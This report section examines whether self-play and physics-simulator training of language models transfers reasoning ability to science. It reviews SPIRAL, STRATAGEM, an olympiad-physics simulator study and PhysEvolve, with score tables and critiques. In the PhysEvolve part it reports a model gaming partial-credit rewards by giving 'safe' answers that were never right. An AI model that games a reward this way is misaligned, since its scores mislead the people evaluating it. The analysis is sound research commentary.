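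### What would count as evidence

A model supports this argument only if it improves at tasks it hasn't practised. The coding model in Absolute Zero got better at mathematics without practising it, although the two subjects are closely related.

The model also has to improve more than a control, a copy of the same model given different training. Many of these experiments start from "base" models, which have learned to continue text but not to answer questions. A base model may work out an answer but keep writing without putting it where the marking program checks for it. Almost any training that rewards usable answers would raise its score, even if its reasoning didn't improve.

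A test used to draw conclusions about science should also take its answers from measurement. The answer to a problem about a frictionless pulley follows from Newton's laws, so a model can solve it without knowing how real pulleys behave. The most demanding test would be to have the model predict the results of experiments that nobody has done, and then run those experiments.

### From card games to mathematics

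In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three simple games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn Poker. Kuhn Poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives a card, and can then bet one more chip. The same model plays both sides and receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

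The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. The training software therefore subtracts the average result for that game and side from each reward. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave little more than its moves.

After training, the models took eight tests that had nothing to do with the games. Six were in mathematics. GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of academic subjects. As a control, copies of the same models learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. These are the average scores on the eight tests:

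| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models already trained to answer questions gained 2.0 and 1.4. This suggests that much of the improvement came from learning to give usable answers. Octothinker rose from 22.1% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 33.8%. The clearest evidence is a dice game that none of the models had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games against one of Google's Gemini models. After training only on noughts and crosses, which is unlikely to teach much about dice, it won 97.6%, the same share as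 an instruction-tuned model without any self-play.

Learning to answer can't explain the whole result, because imitation teaches that too, and self-play beat imitation in all five models. Self-play also worked better than practice against a fixed opponent. A model trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but it gained less on the reasoning tests than it did with self-play. Liu and colleagues think it had found weaknesses in its opponent to exploit, which is harder when the opponent improves as fast as the learner.

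Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for three habits in the models' written reasoning: working through cases, looking for patterns, and calculating expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. For example, a player who holds the jack and faces a bet can't win, so the model works through the two cases, finds that folding loses one chip and calling loses two, and folds. Late in training, the model worked through cases in 72% of games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It looked for patterns in 35% of games and 45% of solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

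The drop for expected values isn't necessarily a failure to transfer, because most mathematics problems don't involve chance. The close match for case analysis also doesn't prove that the model learned case analysis from poker, since language models are trained on plenty of mathematics that uses it before they play any games.

Going through cases is also more reliable in a game than in science. A player with the jack knows that the opponent has the queen or the king, because the deck has no other cards. A geneticist who listed possible explanations for McClintock's mottled maize would probably have left out the right one.

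### Rewarding abstract reasoning

A model can win at poker by memorising that a king beats a queen, which is no help with anything else. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore tried to reward the more general kind of reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games but had GPT-4 read a sample of the transcripts and score them. One score, *φ*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The other, *ψ*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and stays coherent from turn to turn. If *A* is the reward for the result of the game, adjusted for which side the model played, the new reward is:

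*A* · *φ* + 0.2*ψ*

A win with *A* = 1, *φ* = 0.5 and *ψ* = 1 therefore earns 0.7. Because *φ* also multiplies penalties, the formula oddly penalizes a model more for losing after abstract reasoning than for losing after reasoning about kings and queens.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions in this test, the model's score doubled from 10% to 20%. That is three more correct answers. Feng and colleagues also retrained a model with the original SPIRAL code as a control, and it did much worse than Liu and colleagues had reported:

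| Test | SPIRAL as first reported | SPIRAL as rerun | With the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.6% → 19.7% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 20% |
| AMC 2023 | 42.4% → 61.6% | 50% → 45% | 50% → 60% |
| Average of the eight tests | 34.0% → 44.5% | 33.1% → 37.5% | 33.1% → 43.3% |

The last two averages in the bottom row were calculated for this report from the separate scores. They show a gain from ordinary self-play of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. The two teams used different hardware and probably marked the tests differently, so neither figure is simply wrong. But the discrepancy is as large as the improvement the new reward is supposed to bring, and the best average from Feng and colleagues is slightly below the one first reported for SPIRAL.

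GPT-4 also scores the reasoning for generality, not correctness. In one transcript that Feng and colleagues present as a formal expected-value calculation, the model holds a jack and puts the loss from folding at 0 and the risk of calling at 2 chips. The 2 includes the chip the model has already paid, but the 0 does not. Counting that chip in both figures would make the loss from folding 1, and leaving it out of both would make the risk of calling 1, but the model would have folded either way.

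### From simulated pulleys to Olympiad problems

Physics problems are closer to science than card games are. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that assembles random scenes from blocks, pulleys, springs and similar parts. The physics simulator MuJoCo runs each scene, and the program turns the result into a question, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. A language model answers the question and receives a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulator's. This isn't self-play, because the model doesn't write the questions.

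Some questions can be answered with a shortcut. For example, if a small block rests on a wedge and the two never slide apart, a model can treat them as one object and still get the right number. To filter out such questions, the program removes or glues together parts of each scene, runs it again, and discards the question if the answer stays the same. This removed about 15% of the questions. The smallest model reached 13.2% on Olympiad problems with the filter and 7.1% without it.

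The test consisted of 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Training raised the scores of five models by 4 to 8 points. The strongest rose from 35.6% to 40.0%, a gain of between three and four problems. The smallest, with three billion parameters, started at 5.7%. A control copy of it, trained only on 17,000 mathematics problems, reached 10.0%, so practice without any physics produced more than half of the gain. The control's result is modest support for the argument that skill carries over.

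In one case, the skill extended to a scene that the simulator lacked the parts to build, a rocket leaving a planet near a star. A larger model failed this problem in all eight attempts before training and solved it in four of eight afterwards.

Olympiad problems are themselves idealised, however. In one from 2012, the task is to find the boundary of the region that a ball thrown at speed *v* can reach, given that the boundary has the form *z* = *z*₀ − *kx*². A throw straight up gives *z*₀ = *v*²/2*g*. The longest throw, at 45°, lands at *x* = *v*²/*g*, where *z* is zero, so *k* = *g*/2*v*². Before training, a model wrongly used the path of the 45° throw as the boundary and got twice the correct value of *k*, but after training it got the correct value.

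The trained model's answer is correct for the problem but not for a real ball. At 40 metres per second, a speed that professional baseball pitchers reach, the formula gives a longest throw of 163 metres. The longest recorded throw of a baseball is about 136 metres, because air slows the ball down. The simulator and the official solution share the assumptions of textbook mechanics, so a higher score can't show that the model now predicts real events better. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that simulators may encode assumptions that don't hold in the real world.

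### A physics engine in place of an interpreter

In Absolute Zero, a model wrote programs and an interpreter ran them to determine what they did. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried a direct translation of this method to physics. A model that can read both text and video writes a program describing a scene, a physics simulator runs it, and the same model then answers questions about the result. This version failed for two reasons.

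First, the software ran each scene only once, so it could generate questions about where a ball would land but not about where the ball would have landed without a certain wall. In 100 rounds of training, it produced no questions of the second kind.

The other problem was partial credit. A program's output is either right or wrong, but a predicted position almost never matches a simulated one exactly, so the software gave some credit for close answers. On questions about what would happen next, the model's average credit was 0.37, yet none of its answers were right. It had learned to give safe answers that earned partial credit, such as claiming that an object started at rest.

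Partial credit also misled the formula that was supposed to favour problems of the right difficulty:

*r* = 1 − 2|*a* − 0.5|

Here *a* is the solver's average score, and *r* is highest when the solver succeeds half of the time. A true success rate of 0 would give an *r* of 0, marking the problem as useless for training, but an average credit of 0.37 gives an *r* of 0.74, which makes the problem look nearly ideal.

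Hu and colleagues fixed both problems. Their software runs each scene, removes a wall and the other balls, and runs it again with everything else identical. It then generates a multiple-choice question, such as which pit the ball would have dropped into, and keeps the question only if removing the wall changes the answer. Simulators have an advantage here because no laboratory can repeat an event this exactly.

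They tested the result on simulated scenes and on videos of the real world:

| Test | Questions | Before training | Direct translation | PhysEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: how to get a ball into a given pit | 90 | 20.0% | 25.6% | 44.4% |
| Simulated: what happens if a wall is removed | 122 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 51.6% |
| Real video: what happens next | 896 | 55.9% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Real video: what would happen after a change | 573 | 42.8% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
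| Real video: all questions | 3,057 | 53.9% | 55.8% | 54.5% |

The largest gain, 24.4 points, comes from 22 more correct answers on simulated scenes. These scenes contain soft objects, while the model had practised only with rigid ones, so it applied what it had learned to something new. But the questions were almost word for word the ones it had trained on, including the option of removing a wall "and other balls".

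On real video the gains were 2.5 and 2.3 points, and the version that Hu and colleagues set out to correct scored higher overall. The results on individual skills don't suggest that the model transferred particular physical knowledge either. It got worse at predicting collisions in real videos, even though it had practised collisions in simulation, and better at predicting how liquids flow, which it had never practised. Each version was trained only once, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

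Of these tests, predicting what happens next in a real video comes closest to having measured answers, because a camera recorded what happened. Nobody can film what would have happened if something had been different, so the answers to those questions presumably rest on people's judgement. The recorded events are also everyday ones that people already understand.

### Research-level questions

The hardest science questions in these experiments come from exams and textbooks. On mechanics problems alone, the 32-billion-parameter model trained by Prabhudesai and colleagues improved by 5.6 points at postgraduate level, from 32.2% to 37.8%, but by only 0.5 points at undergraduate level. Training on simple scenes therefore helped with difficult problems whose answers were already known. On GPQA Diamond, the DeepSeek model already trained to reason gained one point from SPIRAL, or about two of the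 198 questions. In 2026, rewarding abstract reasoning added less than two points over ordinary self-play.

Stronger systems have contributed to research. OpenAI's models have proved new theorems, and two of Co-Scientist's drug suggestions worked in liver cells. Only the drug result depended on measurement. The published account of it doesn't compare Co-Scientist with a version of the same model that had practised less mathematics or programming, so it can't show whether that practice helped.

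Most self-play research has also used tasks whose answers software can check. Yu and colleagues connect this with the "verifier's law", the idea that progress on a task depends on how easy it is to verify. The lack of evidence from experimental science is therefore not strong evidence that reasoning skills fail to carry over.

Training directly on open scientific questions would avoid the need for transfer, but it would require a suitable reward. Nobody has settled how to score novelty, impact or reproducibility, and the right standard for judging a project may become clear only after many experiments. A language model could act as judge, but Yu and colleagues found that style easily misleads such judges. They collected 150 cases in which a worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. On average, nine models preferred the better answer only 36–54% of the time, which is roughly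 chance. Given written criteria, they did so 64–84% of the time, but such criteria are harder to write for an unexpected discovery than for an essay.

### Choosing better experiments

Defenders of the argument can reply that reasoning is useful even if it doesn't replace experiments, because it can help scientists choose them. An experiment can't decide between candidate explanations if they all predict the same result, and a good reasoner will see this before anyone runs it. In some of the training described here, the model practises a similar judgement. The software discards questions whose answers stay the same when part of the scene is removed, so the model has to work out which parts matter.

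Halving the possibilities with each test saves far less time with ten explanations than with a million compounds. Suppose the ten are equally likely and each experiment takes a month. Testing them one at a time takes 5.4 months on average, and halving takes 3.4. Saving two months is worthwhile but won't transform a field, and it depends on the right explanation being among the ten. If it isn't, careful reasoning will eliminate the wrong explanations faster, so researchers will sooner reach a result that fits none of them.

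None of the four training experiments tested whether models became better at choosing experiments. A laboratory could test this with two copies of one model, one of which had extra practice at games or proofs. Each copy would pick compounds from the same catalogue, and chemists would test them without knowing which copy had chosen which. If practice raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, the laboratory would need to test about 430 compounds from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A laboratory that tested 100 compounds a year in total would need nearly nine years.
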